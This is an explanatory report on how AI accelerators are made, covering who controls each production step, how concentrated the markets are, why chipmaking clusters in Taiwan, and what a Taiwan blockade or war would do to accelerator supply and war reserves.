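# Concentrated chip production and the war reserve of AI accelerators

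## How is an AI accelerator made, and who controls each step?

An AI accelerator is a processor package for training or running artificial intelligence models. Examples include Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) and Huawei's Ascend chips. Large data centers hold tens of thousands of them, and an AI company's supply largely determines how big a model it can train and how many customers it can serve. Few places can make them. Most companies that sell accelerators own no chip factories and send their designs to the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which does most of its advanced work in Taiwan. China claims Taiwan as its own territory and has refused to rule out taking it by force.

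A war over Taiwan could therefore cause a cut-off, a lasting stop to deliveries of chips or parts from a foreign supplier, just when armed forces wanted more computing. One response is autarky, which means carrying out every production step and making every input at home. A more modest response is a war reserve, which is computing capacity that a state can count on in war, whether stored in a warehouse, already running in a data center or still to be produced. How far a state can trust this reserve depends on which production steps remain and who carries them out.

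An accelerator has three main parts: a logic die that does the calculating, stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that feed it data, and advanced packaging that joins the two. The *AI chip components documentation* from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, defines these parts much as the industry does. Design comes before these parts are made, and server assembly comes after.

### Design

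Engineers use specialized software to lay out the billions of transistors on a logic die. The American companies Synopsys and Cadence and the German group Siemens dominate the market for this software. The economist Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, puts their combined share at 74 percent.

The accelerator designers are mostly American as well. Voronoi's *Ranked The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* compares their shipments in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the computing capacity of an H100, an Nvidia accelerator from 2023. In the last quarter of 2025 Nvidia shipped 2.96 million H100-equivalents, or 65.5 percent of the total for five large designers. Google followed with 976,000, then AMD with 226,000, Amazon with 221,000 and Huawei, the only Chinese firm of the five, with 132,000. The unit is based on each chip's peak rate of 8-bit arithmetic and does not account for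 memory speed, which matters a great deal when a finished model answers users.

Akimitsu uses analysts' estimates to put the leading designer's share much higher, at about 86 percent. The gap is probably due to the many TPUs that Google installs in its own data centers, which would be included in a count of computing capacity but not in a count of sales.

After a cut-off, Nvidia's engineers in California could still design accelerators, but they would have nowhere to send the designs to be made.

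### The logic die

The finished design goes to a foundry, a company that makes chips for others in factories called fabs. The fab starts with wafers, polished discs of silicon each large enough for many dies. Five firms supply 90 percent of the world's blank wafers, according to Akimitsu. Machines coat the wafer with a light-sensitive film, project a pattern onto the film, etch the pattern into the surface and add new material, repeating the cycle until they have built up layers of transistors and wiring. A saw then cuts the wafer into dies. Some dies always fail, and the share that work, called the yield, strongly affects the cost of each good die.

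Chipmakers call each generation of manufacturing process a node and name it in nanometers (nm), although the number no longer matches any one measurement on the chip. Leading-edge nodes are the most advanced generations in volume production at a given time. The accelerators of 2024 and 2025 mainly used TSMC's 5 nm and 3 nm families of nodes. The finest layers of these chips require EUV lithography, which prints patterns with extreme ultraviolet light. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes EUV machines commercially.

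TSMC's hold on production of the logic die is very strong but not total. It makes roughly 90 percent of the world's most advanced chips, according to *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Intel, in the United States, and Samsung, in South Korea, both brought 2 nm devices to market before TSMC, in the first quarter of 2026 (TechInsights, *McClean Report May 2026*, 2026), but these were processors for personal computers and phones. Samsung has also won some accelerator work, including an order for Nvidia's Groq 3 (Zeng, *AI Compute Boom Propels Foundry 2.0 Market to USD 360 billion*, IDC, 2026).

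Epoch AI's *AI chip supply chain constraints* estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together took only about 12 percent of the advanced logic dies made in 2025, but more than 90 percent of the world's HBM and of TSMC-type advanced packaging. The remaining logic dies went to phones, laptops and other processors. In an emergency, a government with a working leading-edge fab could in principle switch wafers from phone chips to accelerators, but memory and packaging have no comparable slack. The slack in logic has also been shrinking. By May 2026, CNAS counted logic wafers among the tightest constraints on accelerator supply, with TSMC's 3 nm lines running near or above their planned capacity and new fabs taking two to four years to build.

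### High-bandwidth memory

A logic die can process data far faster than ordinary memory can supply it. HBM narrows this gap by stacking several dies of DRAM, the standard working memory of computers, and placing the stack right beside the logic die. Stacking takes more manufacturing capacity, and CNAS estimates that a gigabyte of HBM uses three to four times as many memory wafers as a gigabyte of standard DRAM.

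Three companies make HBM. In the second quarter of 2026, SK Hynix had 50 percent of HBM revenue, Samsung 33 percent and Micron 18 percent, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) (the shares add up to 101 because of rounding). A year earlier, SK Hynix had 64 percent. Counterpoint's research director expects Samsung to take the lead in 2027, according to ITHome's *Counterpoint：三季度全球 DRAM 营收逼近 2000 亿美元，同比大增 369% 实现超级周期* (2026), a Chinese news report. The lead would stay in South Korea, since both companies are South Korean. Together they hold about 83 percent of the market, and Micron, an American company, holds the rest.

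China's largest DRAM maker, CXMT, had 9 percent of the overall DRAM market in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Korea Times' *Samsung retains top spots in global DRAM market in Q3* (2026), but it does not appear in Counterpoint's HBM ranking. Herald Business' *South Korea to lead global memory chip market through 2031* (2026) summarizes a Yole Group analysis that found CXMT's process comparable to one the leading manufacturers commercialized in 2019.

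These market shares understate how much memory production depends on the foundries. Every HBM stack has a base die at the bottom, which manages the data traffic between the memory above it and the processor next to it. Zeng notes that Samsung makes the base die for HBM4, the newest generation, on its own 4 nm logic process. A memory company that doesn't have an advanced foundry has to buy its base dies from a company that does.

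### Advanced packaging

For most of the industry's history, packaging was the cheap last step, in which a factory put a finished die into a protective case with metal contacts. Accelerators need a quite different method because, as Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI chip components explorer* explains, conventional packaging cannot fit enough connections between logic and memory into so small a space. TSMC's main method is CoWoS, or chip-on-wafer-on-substrate, named for the order of its steps. TSMC sets the logic dies and the HBM stacks side by side on a silicon interposer, a thin layer of very fine wiring that is itself made on a wafer. It then mounts the assembly on a substrate, the base that connects it to a circuit board.

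One version of the method, CoWoS-S, uses one solid interposer and can hold two compute dies and eight HBM stacks. Larger accelerators, including the current ones from Nvidia and AMD, use CoWoS-L, in which small silicon bridges inside the interposer carry the fastest connections. TrendForce, a Taiwanese market research firm, expects CoWoS-L to remain the mainstream choice until 2028, according to *集邦：隨光罩極限突破 台積電CoWoS-L穩居先進封裝主流至2028年*, a report on the Taiwanese news site UDN.

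Akimitsu, using TrendForce data for 2025, puts TSMC's share of this kind of packaging at 90 percent. Another research firm, DIGITIMES, forecasts that 26 million high-end cloud accelerators will ship in 2027, 85.8 percent of them in TSMC packages, according to UDN's *2027年先進封裝晶片由台積電主導 CoWoS 外溢帶動 OSAT 需求增5.5倍*.

Alternatives are growing because TSMC cannot keep up with demand. Intel's EMIB uses silicon bridges in the substrate instead of a large interposer, and Amazon plans to use it for some of its Trainium 3 accelerators in the first half of 2027. ASE of Taiwan and Amkor of the United States offer methods similar to CoWoS. Analysts in UDN's *台積電 CoWoS 產能擴產仍無法跟上 AI 需求 訂單外溢非台積電陣營* expect TSMC's capacity to grow from 130,000 CoWoS wafers a month at the end of 2026 to 260,000 at the end of 2028. They expect ASE, Amkor and others to have the equivalent of 110,000 by then, and Intel 40,000 to 45,000.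 TSMC's share of capacity would then fall to between 63 and 70 percent, depending on whether the 110,000 includes Intel.

That would change who does the packaging more than where it happens. Zeng estimates that firms based in Taiwan and China hold over 70 percent of the market for outsourced assembly and testing, so work that moves from TSMC to ASE may stay in Taiwan. For the United States, the most awkward dependence on Taiwan involves chips made on its own soil. TSMC's first fab in Arizona makes 4 nm chips, but TecnoAndroid's *TSMC CoWoS* reported in September 2026 that the company flies the wafers to Taiwan for packaging because all its packaging capacity is there. TSMC plans packaging plants in Arizona, but until they open, logic dies made at the Arizona fab must still go to Taiwan to be packaged into accelerators.

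### Server assembly

An accelerator can't work on its own, so assemblers mount it on a board with central processing units (CPUs), ordinary DRAM, networking chips, power supplies and cooling, then install the boards in racks. Taiwanese contract manufacturers such as Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron do much of this work, at plants in Taiwan, Mexico, the United States and elsewhere. Assembly needs no EUV machines or chip-grade clean rooms, so it is much easier to move than fabrication.

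The other parts in the rack deserve more attention than its assembly. Counterpoint, as reported by ITHome, finds that the ratio of GPUs to CPUs in data centers has dropped from four to one to two to one and is heading toward parity, because AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks) give CPUs more to do. Nvidia's newest server CPU, the Vera, also goes through advanced packaging, which TSMC plans to share with outside firms. A state that stockpiles accelerators would need to store CPUs too, since the accelerators would be of little use without them.

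Epoch AI's *AI chip sales* counts accelerators when they are ready to install, but notes that they can take additional time to come online. It also notes that a data center typically draws about twice the total rated power of its accelerators.

### Concentration at each step

Economists usually measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI). The formula squares each firm's percentage share of the market and adds up the results:

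HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

A market with one firm scores 100², or 10,000, and a market with four equal firms scores 4 × 25², or 2,500. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the equivalent number of equal-sized firms, which is often easier to picture. American competition authorities call a market highly concentrated above 1,800; until 2023 the threshold was 2,500.

For HBM, Akimitsu reports an index of 4,174, which corresponds to shares of 57, 22 and 21 percent. Counterpoint's newer shares give 50² + 33² + 18², or about 3,900, equivalent to roughly two and a half equal firms. The table gives the newest figures for the whole chain. Indexes marked with an asterisk are calculated from the shares in the same row; the others come from Akimitsu.

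| Step | Leading firms and market share | Home of the leading firms | HHI | Source of shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design software | Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens, 74% together | United States, Germany | 2,030 | Akimitsu, 2025 data |
| Accelerator design | Nvidia 65.5%, Google 22%, AMD 5%, Amazon 5%, Huawei 3% | United States; China for Huawei | about 4,800* | Voronoi, Q4 2025 |
| EUV machines | ASML 100% | Netherlands | about 10,000 | Akimitsu |
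| Fabrication, most advanced chips | TSMC about 90% | Taiwan | at least 8,100* | CNAS, May 2026 |
| Fabrication, all foundry revenue | TSMC 72.5%, Samsung 5.9%, SMIC 5.4% | Taiwan, South Korea, China | about 5,350* | TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) |
| HBM | SK Hynix 50%, Samsung 33%, Micron 18% | South Korea, United States | about 3,900* | Counterpoint Research, Q2 2026 |
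| Advanced packaging (CoWoS) | TSMC 90% | Taiwan | 8,100 | Akimitsu, 2025 data |
| Server assembly | Foxconn, Quanta, Wistron and others | Taiwan | no figure | none |
| Cloud data centers | Amazon, Microsoft and Google, 63% together | United States | 1,410 | Akimitsu, 2025 data |

The index treats firms in the same country as independent of each other. That makes sense for price competition but much less for war, because a blockade or a missile campaign would hit neighboring firms together. Combining SK Hynix and Samsung into a single South Korean share raises the HBM index from about 3,900 to about 7,200.

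A step with a high index can still cost little. Akimitsu separates the danger of a higher price from the danger of a lost supply with a standard result from the theory of costs. If an input accounts for a share θ of a product's cost, a 1 percent rise in the input's price raises the product's cost by θ percent. Epoch AI's *AI chip component cost shares* puts logic dies at 13 to 14 percent of what the four big American designers spent on components in the last quarter of 2025, packaging at 15 percent, HBM at 63 percent and auxiliary parts at 9 percent. If TSMC doubled its price for logic dies, the component bill would rise by about 14 percent, and buyers who already cannot get enough accelerators would most likely pay it. If the dies stopped coming, no accelerators could be made at any price. The same holds further upstream. Gallium, for example, adds almost nothing to the cost of a chip, but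 China produces about 99 percent of the primary supply. A war reserve therefore has to hold physical stocks rather than money to outbid other buyers.

### Why estimates of Taiwan's share differ

Published figures for Taiwan's share of chipmaking range from under half to more than 90 percent, mostly because they count different things.

The broadest measure is capacity, the number of wafers that all foundries could process across all nodes. *Taiwan continues to dominate the leading edge* (van Gerven) reports TrendForce estimates, apparently from 2023, that Taiwan has 46 percent of this capacity, China 26 percent, South Korea 12 percent and the United States 6 percent. Much of it is for older, simpler chips used in cars and household goods.

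Taiwan's share was higher, at 68 percent, for nodes of 16/14 nm and below. The upper end of this range, which TrendForce calls advanced, is about a decade old and far too coarse for the logic die of a current accelerator. By a stricter measure, capacity that uses EUV machines, Taiwan's share was 80 percent. Both figures come from the same set of estimates as the 46 percent, and new fabs abroad may have lowered Taiwan's shares somewhat since then.

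Figures around 90 percent refer to the output of the most advanced chips. Output can differ from capacity because a fab with low yields or few customers counts toward world capacity but adds little to the supply of chips. CNAS's "roughly 90 percent" is the newest such figure, but it covers TSMC as a company, including its Arizona output. Akimitsu gives 92 percent for the island of Taiwan, citing research from 2021, before the Arizona fab opened and before Intel and Samsung reached 2 nm. Taiwan's share today is probably a little below both figures, though no newer count seems to establish how far below.

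TrendForce gives TSMC 72.5 percent of foundry revenue in the second quarter of 2026. This is far above its share of wafers because an advanced wafer sells for many times the price of an old one. The figure counts all of TSMC's fabs, wherever they are, but not the chips that Intel and Samsung make for themselves. Including those chips lowers the share sharply. Zeng forecasts that TSMC will have 44 percent of what IDC calls "Foundry 2.0" in 2026, a $360 billion market that includes packaging, testing, photomasks and companies like Intel that make their own designs. The two numbers are compatible, since four quarters at TSMC's second-quarter revenue of $40.2 billion would come to about $161 billion, or 45 percent of IDC's larger total.

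TrendForce expected Taiwan's share of advanced capacity to fall to 60 percent in 2027. SemiMedia's *Global chip capacity shifts as U.S. advanced node share seen reaching 28%* (2025) gives TrendForce's forecast for 2030, which is about 55 percent for Taiwan and about 28 percent for the United States. The forecast still seems to define advanced capacity as 16/14 nm and below. If so, it is a poor measure of accelerator supply, because a 14 nm line in the United States would count toward the 28 percent but couldn't make current logic dies. The best measures are the share of output at the most advanced nodes and the share of CoWoS packaging, and both are still near 90 percent.

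### Four forms of war reserve

No country is self-sufficient in accelerators. Taiwan buys its EUV machines from the Netherlands and most of its HBM from South Korea. The United States has the designers, a memory maker and some leading-edge fabs, but it depends on foreign suppliers for lithography and packaging. Full self-sufficiency would mean reproducing every step in the table at home, along with the supply of chemicals, metals and machine parts that each step needs. A war reserve requires less and can take four forms.

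A state can stockpile finished accelerators. Because they have already been made, it doesn't matter who carried out each production step, and a country with no chip industry could hold such a reserve if it had the money and a willing seller. It would also need the CPUs, servers, buildings and electricity to run them. The reserve is finite and would shrink as accelerators broke, since there would be no replacements.

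A state can also store parts, usually in a proposed die bank, which is a stock of finished but unpackaged logic dies. Since logic makes up only about 14 percent of component spending, the money for one accelerator's full set of components would buy the logic dies for about seven. But the dies are useless until they are packaged with HBM, which has to happen after the war has begun. A die bank in Texas that relied on CoWoS lines in Taiwan would be useless if the war cut off those lines. Stored parts replace only the steps that come before storage, so a state with a die bank can do without a leading-edge fab but still needs packaging capacity and memory within reach.

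Priority access is a legal or contractual right to use privately owned accelerators in an emergency, or to be served first. It draws on the installed base, meaning all the accelerators already in data centers, so it requires no new production. Unlike autarky, which tries to guarantee future supply, it redistributes machines that companies have already paid for. It suits some countries far better than others. American firms run the largest clouds, and Washington has jurisdiction over them, but a government whose ministries rent computing from data centers abroad may have no provider it can compel.

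Finally, a state can rely on production that would survive a cut-off, the only option that can keep adding accelerators for as long as the war lasts. Every step, and every input that fabs cannot stock in advance, must be outside both the enemy's control and the war zone. Unlike autarky, this does not require the whole chain to be domestic, so allied fabs can count, as can trusted suppliers, which a government has vetted against tampering, design theft or loss of access. A single exposed step is enough to fail the requirement, so TSMC's Arizona wafers do not meet it as long as they are packaged in Taiwan. A Samsung logic die with Samsung memory, packaged outside Taiwan, might meet it in a war confined to the island, but would not if the war also closed South Korea's ports.

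## Why is production concentrated in so few firms and places?

Bown and Wang (2024), in *Semiconductors and Modern Industrial Policy*, trace how the United States' share of world chipmaking capacity fell from 37 percent in 1990 to 12 percent in 2020, while most new fabs went up in East Asia. Government subsidies helped determine which places gained capacity. But production tends to concentrate in a few large firms mainly because of the economics of making chips, which would also apply to any state that tried to build a war reserve from new production.

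### The fixed cost of a fab

By the early 2020s, a leading-edge fab cost more than $20 billion to build and equip. The owner spends nearly all of that before selling any wafers, and the machines lose value even when idle. If, for example, a company spreads $20 billion over five years and makes 30,000 wafers a month, the plant adds about $11,000 to the cost of each wafer, on top of silicon, chemicals, power and staff. If orders fill only half the fab, that figure doubles to about $22,000.

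A foundry with many customers can therefore undercut one with few, even if both own identical machines, and it can also afford the next fab. TSMC plans to spend $60 billion to $64 billion on plant and equipment in 2026 (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged*, 2026), and it had 66.4 percent of its third-quarter revenue left after production costs. Intel's foundry division lost $1.9 billion in the same quarter (Hsiao, *Intel slashes 18A costs by 40% as foundry posts US$1.9 billion loss*, 2026). To help pay for its expansion, Intel sold $23 billion of new shares (Intel, 2026), enough to cover about four and a half months of TSMC's planned spending.

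### The split between designers and foundries

Until the 1980s most chip companies designed their own chips and made them in their own fabs. TSMC broke with this in 1987 by making only chips that other companies had designed. The Taiwanese government put in $100 million and recruited Morris Chang, who had run Texas Instruments' chip business, to lead the company.

TSMC began as a spin-off from a public laboratory in Taiwan, which had set up a pilot plant in the mid-1970s with help from the American firm RCA (Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues, 2026, *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector*). The state carried the risk of the early research, then passed the technology to private industry through licenses and spin-offs. The timing also helped. In 1986 the United States had pressed Japan into limiting its chip exports, and Bown and Wang argue that the higher prices that followed made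 it profitable for new producers in Taiwan and South Korea to enter the market.

Once chip designers could rent a fab, they no longer had to build one. By Goldberg and colleagues' count, roughly 90 percent of all semiconductor firms, including Nvidia, are now fabless, meaning they have no fabs of their own. The split between design and manufacturing opened chip design to many more companies while sending their orders to a few foundries. Pooling these orders suits the economics of a fab, since a foundry with phone, computer and AI customers can keep its machines busy when one of those markets slumps.

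Trust also matters, because a designer has to show the foundry its most valuable secrets. TSMC sells no chips of its own design, but Samsung and Intel do, so some of their potential foundry customers would be handing designs to a competitor.

### Yield and the size of the die

Large dies are harder to make than small ones, and the logic dies in accelerators are among the largest in production. The simplest model of yield treats defects as specks that land on the wafer at random. If A is the area of the die and D the average number of defects per square centimeter, each die catches A·D defects on average. The chance that it catches none is

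Y = exp(−A·D)

An 8 cm² die, about the size of the one in an H100, has a yield of 67 percent at 0.05 defects per cm², 45 percent at 0.1, and 20 percent at 0.2. A standard wafer has room for about 60 such dies, so it would give about 40, 27 or 12 good ones. A follower with 0.2 defects per cm² therefore gets less than half as many good dies per wafer as a leader with 0.1. On a 1 cm² phone processor, the same follower would hardly fall behind.

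Designers reduce this effect by salvaging partly defective dies. An accelerator's logic die consists largely of identical computing blocks, so designers can include spares and switch off the blocks that fail. The H100's die, for example, has 144 of these blocks, and Nvidia sells its main version with 132 active. If repeated blocks fill three quarters of an 8 cm² die and the spares can make up for any defect there, only a defect in the remaining 2 cm² ruins the die. The last column shows the yields under these assumptions.

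| Defects per cm² | 1 cm² phone processor | 8 cm² die, no salvage | 8 cm² die, defects fatal in 2 cm² only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 95% | 67% | 90% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 45% | 82% |
| 0.2 | 82% | 20% | 67% |

With salvage, the follower gets about 82 percent as many usable dies as the leader, compared with 45 percent without it. The three-quarters share is an assumption, and real designs vary. Real defects also tend to cluster, which leaves more clean dies than the formula predicts. Designers can also split the die in two. At 0.2 defects per cm², each 4 cm² half has a yield of 45 percent, but a packaging plant then has to join the halves.

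Even with salvage, a fab with more defects produces fewer dies with nearly every block working, so its customers must accept slower accelerators or give up more of each die to spares. Spare blocks also don't help when all the dies on a wafer are too slow or use too much power.

In peacetime a buyer might tolerate a low yield because logic dies are a small part of an accelerator's cost, but in a shortage the lost output matters more. Without salvage, the follower in this example would need 2.2 times as many wafers, and therefore machines, to match the leader's output.

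### Learning by doing

Defect density falls with practice. Engineers trace failures to a particular machine or step, adjust it and run more wafers to check the fix, so a fab with more orders gets more chances to improve. Economists call this learning by doing, and usually measure it as the fall in unit cost each time cumulative output doubles. Irwin and Klenow, whom Bown and Wang cite, found that this fall was 20 percent for DRAM from 1974 to 1992.

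Goldberg and colleagues have produced the main modern estimate for chips other than memory. They used 17,089 survey responses from fabless companies about the wafers they bought between 2004 and 2019, inferred the foundries' costs from the prices, and controlled for wages, quality and competition. In their model, cost is proportional to H^γ, where H is experience:

H = 1 + own output of this technology + α × own output of other technologies + μ × other countries' output of this technology

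The estimates are −0.36 for γ, 0.18 for α and 0.14 for μ. Doubling H cuts cost by about 22 percent (95 percent confidence interval 16 to 28 percent), because 2^−0.36 is about 0.78. With μ at 0.14, a foundry learns about seven times as much from a wafer it makes itself as from one made in another country. But the rest of the world often makes more than seven times as many wafers as any one foundry, so a foundry probably learns more in total from foreign production than from its own.

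The evidence for this spread across borders is latecomers' prices. When Chinese foundries began making 90 nm chips, they charged much less from the start than the earlier Taiwanese and Japanese foundries, and their prices then fell slowly. If foundries could learn only from their own output of each technology, the same data would imply a learning rate of just 4.5 percent.

The learning rate is less certain than the confidence interval suggests. *International Spillovers of Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector* (Goldberg, Juhasz and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the work, used the same survey and estimated the rate at 44 percent, with foreign output counting for one twentieth as much as a foundry's own. The survey stops in 2019, before foundries began volume production at 5 nm and 3 nm, and identifies each foundry only by country. It is good evidence that foundries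 learn and that this learning crosses borders, but it doesn't measure how far Samsung or Intel trails TSMC today.

If followers learn so much from the leader, learning alone should not create a lasting monopoly. TSMC stays ahead partly by moving to a new node before others have mastered the old one, and some of its experience carries over. It has also priced for the long run. Chang described how Texas Instruments cut prices every quarter in the late 1960s, even when the market did not require it, to win orders and move down the learning curve faster. Goldberg and colleagues estimate that if foundries had ignored the value of future learning, Taiwanese wafers would typically have cost 9 percent more and Japanese wafers 2 percent more. Those estimates cover a period before the AI boom, and TSMC's recent margins give little sign that it still has to sacrifice profit for volume.

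Followers can also lose access to what others have learned. Goldberg and colleagues found no country outside the United States that had built a chip industry without substantial foreign technology. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan were American allies and could obtain it through licenses and partnerships, but China has had a much harder time doing so.

### Clusters of engineers and suppliers

Much of what engineers learn is hard to write down, so it spreads best among people who work near each other. Bown and Wang describe how a local industry's average costs fall as it grows, because its companies share specialized workers and suppliers. Silicon Valley is the classic example, but the strongest cluster for advanced manufacturing is now in Taiwan.

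Haver Analytics' *From Foundries to Fortunes* (2026) describes chip designers, suppliers, packaging plants and fabs working side by side in Taiwan, where TSMC still bases its leading-edge research and trial production. It concludes that TSMC's foreign fabs extend the Taiwanese system rather than replace it. This is the view of an investor who recommends Taiwanese technology shares, but TSMC's plans are consistent with it. In October 2026 the company said it would build 13 advanced fabs and packaging plants in Taiwan over the next few years and five or six fabs abroad, according to NOWnews' *台積電法說／魏哲家放話拿下全部生意*. It is also converting some 5 nm equipment in Taiwan to 3 nm and coordinating its 7, 5 and 3 nm lines to get more wafers out of them, which a company with one isolated fab has much less room to do.

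Little about Taiwan's geography requires the fabs to be there. Even for the minerals that AI hardware depends on, Akimitsu finds that concentration is lowest in the natural deposits and highest in refining. Companies and governments built these clusters and could in principle build others, though a new cluster would have to compete with established ones that are still growing.

Clusters are risky wherever they are. In February 2021, a winter storm cut power around Austin, Texas, and shut down plants belonging to Samsung, Infineon and NXP, which worsened that year's chip shortage. A company that joins a cluster gets all the savings but bears only part of the damage if the whole cluster stops, because much of the loss falls on carmakers and other customers. This is the main economic argument for governments to pay for fabs elsewhere.

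### Sole suppliers of machines

High fixed costs and long experience have also narrowed the market for chipmaking machines, which five companies dominate. One of them, ASML, spent around two decades developing EUV machines and is the only company that sells them. A rival would have to repeat much of that work to sell to only a handful of buyers, and no fab would have tested its first machines in volume production.

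ASML's monopoly on EUV machines doesn't by itself give one foundry a monopoly on chips, because Samsung and Intel can buy the machines too. Goldberg and colleagues suggest that ASML's engineers may also carry lessons from one foundry to the next, although their data cannot confirm it. But when equipment is scarce, the largest customer has an advantage. TSMC's finance chief said in October 2026 that equipment was in tight supply and that the company worked with toolmakers well in advance to secure it (udn, *台積電重申今年資本支出600-640億美元不變 續估三年投資高於過去*, 2026). A foundry with less certain orders would take a greater risk by committing that early. The Dutch government has never licensed ASML to ship EUV machines to China, which keeps Chinese foundries from competing on equal terms.

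### How price cycles left three memory makers

Memory production became concentrated through a harsher process of boom and bust. One company's standard DRAM is largely interchangeable with another's, so buyers switch easily and prices swing widely. When demand jumps, prices rise and all the makers order new capacity at about the same time. The new fabs open years later, often after demand has cooled, and prices collapse. Because the makers have already paid for the fabs, each keeps producing as long as the price covers its running costs, which prolongs the glut. The companies with the least cash fail or sell themselves to a competitor.

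CNAS counts more than 20 significant memory producers in the 1990s and three main ones today. Access to credit strongly affected which firms survived. Japanese chipmakers of the 1980s belonged to industrial groups with their own banks, so they could keep investing through downturns. In 1990, five of the world's ten largest chip companies were Japanese. South Korea then gave subsidized credit to Samsung and to Hyundai, whose chip business became part of SK Hynix. The German memory maker Qimonda went bankrupt in 2009 and Japan's Elpida in 2012, after which Micron bought Elpida. By 2020, none of the ten largest chip companies was Japanese.

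So the managers of the three survivors have good reason to fear overbuilding. They cut investment in new fabs in 2023 and 2024, while losing money on memory, and then AI companies' orders surged. Some DRAM prices rose by more than 600 percent during 2025, and the head of SK Hynix has said the shortage could last until 2030.

### The shortage of 2026

A fab takes two to four years to build, so the shortage of logic wafers also results from earlier investment decisions. CNAS found that TSMC and the major memory makers invested less in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022, even though ChatGPT came out in late 2022.

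Chipmakers had just been through a false boom. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, carmakers canceled chip orders, and when car sales recovered they found that the foundries had given their production capacity to other customers. By one estimate, the car industry lost $210 billion in revenue in 2021 alone. Customers then began ordering more than they needed, to be sure of getting enough. Chipmakers expanded to meet these inflated orders and ended up with idle capacity.

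When AI orders grew, TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, said he was "very nervous" about whether the demand was real. By November 2025 he said demand for the company's advanced capacity was about three times what it could produce. Use of its 3 nm lines rose from about 70 percent in early 2025 to around 100 percent by year-end, partly because TSMC delayed maintenance. Customers have booked its 2 nm capacity through 2028. TSMC reportedly turned down requests from Nvidia and Broadcom for more wafers while reserving capacity for Apple and other long-standing customers, even at lower prices.

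Weak competition probably made this caution less risky. If TSMC builds too little, most of its customers have to wait, whereas a foundry with strong rivals would risk losing customers for good. If TSMC builds too much, it is left with half-empty fabs that cost $20 billion each.

TSMC has since become much bolder about adding capacity. At its annual meeting in June 2026, Wei said the company was trying not to become the bottleneck (Wang 2026, *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*). By October it had nearly 20 fabs and packaging plants under way. It normally stops adding capacity at a node once it reaches its target, but it had approved another 3 nm fab in Taiwan, due to start production in the first half of 2028. Before committing to this expansion, it sent staff to the United States to check that cloud companies were building their data centers and had power for them. J.P. Morgan expects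 TSMC to add capacity for 117,000 wafers a month in 2027 and 175,000 in 2028, two to three times its usual pace, according to udn's *小摩：台積電產能加速擴張到2028年*.

None of this speeds up construction itself. A government that ordered a fab on the day of a cut-off would wait at least two years for wafers, even if engineers and machines were as easy to get as in peacetime.

### Will the market disperse by itself?

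High prices and long queues ought to attract competitors, which could spread production out without much help from governments. There is some evidence for this from the past year.

Samsung has gained the most. In June, TechSpot's *Samsung's foundry is booming as TSMC struggles with demand* (2026), citing Nikkei Asia, reported that Samsung had orders from or was in talks with Google, Nvidia, Tesla, AMD and BYD. In December, *TSMC’s 2nm Bottleneck Opens Door for Samsung, but Yield Is Key* (Lee, 2026) reported that Amazon was also considering Samsung. Customers have booked practically all the 2 nm capacity of Samsung's first fab in Taylor, Texas, before it opens, according to *퀄컴 놓쳤는데 테일러는 찼다…삼성 2나노, AI칩이 채운다* (조, 2026). But Samsung lost Qualcomm's two flagship phone chips to TSMC this year.

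Intel is further behind as a foundry. *Intel signs first outside customer for its 18A chip process* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Intel announced the first outside customer for 18A, its most advanced process, in November 2026 without naming the company. Intel has cut the cost of 18A by 40 percent, and its foundry's quarterly loss is down from $2.3 billion a year earlier, which Hardwareluxx's *Das Datacenter-Geschäft als Retter* (2026) attributes partly to better yields. Still, the foundry's $6.7 billion of third-quarter revenue came almost entirely from Intel itself. Subtracting the $6.3 billion of sales between Intel's divisions leaves roughly $0.4 billion, in a quarter when TSMC took in about $47 billion.

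The yields cited in favor of Samsung and Intel are hard to interpret because neither comes with a die size. 조 cites a report that the yield of Samsung's first 2 nm process is close to 60 percent. ABC Money's *Intel Lands First External Customer for Its 18A Chips* (2026) reports second-hand that Intel's chief executive put the yield of 18A at roughly 70 percent. If 60 percent is the yield of a 1 cm² die, the simple formula gives a yield of 0.6⁸, or less than 2 percent, for an 8 cm² die, and the salvage assumptions in the table raise that to 36 percent. Starting from 70 percent, the yield is 6 percent without salvage and 49 percent with it. Both companies are in a much stronger position if the figures already describe large dies, but small dies seem more likely, since the first products on both processes were phone and computer processors.

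Liang (2026) argues in *Samsung's US 2nm ramp faces no room for error* that Samsung's comeback depends on reaching competitive yields at Taylor, Texas, where it has to reproduce what its engineers learned in South Korea. The Taylor fabs also take years to bring into production. Samsung broke ground on the first in 2022 and plans mass production in 2027. It scheduled construction of the second to start in November 2026 and expects production in 2030, according to 서 in *삼성전자, 美 테일러 2공장 내달 착공…1.5배 키워 '2나노 승부'*.

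TSMC expects to more than double its 2 nm capacity in 2027, and J.P. Morgan thinks it will stay about one generation ahead of Samsung and Intel. Those two firms will probably become useful second sources by 2030, but much of their new business comes from customers who could not get enough capacity from TSMC. If TSMC's new fabs end the shortage before its rivals' yields catch up, many of those customers will have little commercial reason to stay with Samsung or Intel.

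## What would a war over Taiwan do to the supply of accelerators?

Until Samsung and Intel become dependable second sources, losing access to Taiwan would stop nearly all new supply of accelerators outside China. The length of the stoppage would depend mostly on what happened to the fabs. A blockade would leave them with their machines and staff but cut off their imports and exports. An invasion could leave them standing but idle. In the worst case, one side would destroy them.

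### A blockade

China rehearsed a blockade in its "Justice Mission 2025" exercise, which encircled Taiwan and simulated closing key ports, according to Voronoi. Finished accelerators are small and valuable enough to travel by air, so exports might continue for a while if China blockaded the island only by sea. If China also closed the airspace, exports would stop the same day, as would deliveries of memory from South Korea and wafers from Arizona. TSMC's packaging lines could then run only until the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) already on the island ran out.

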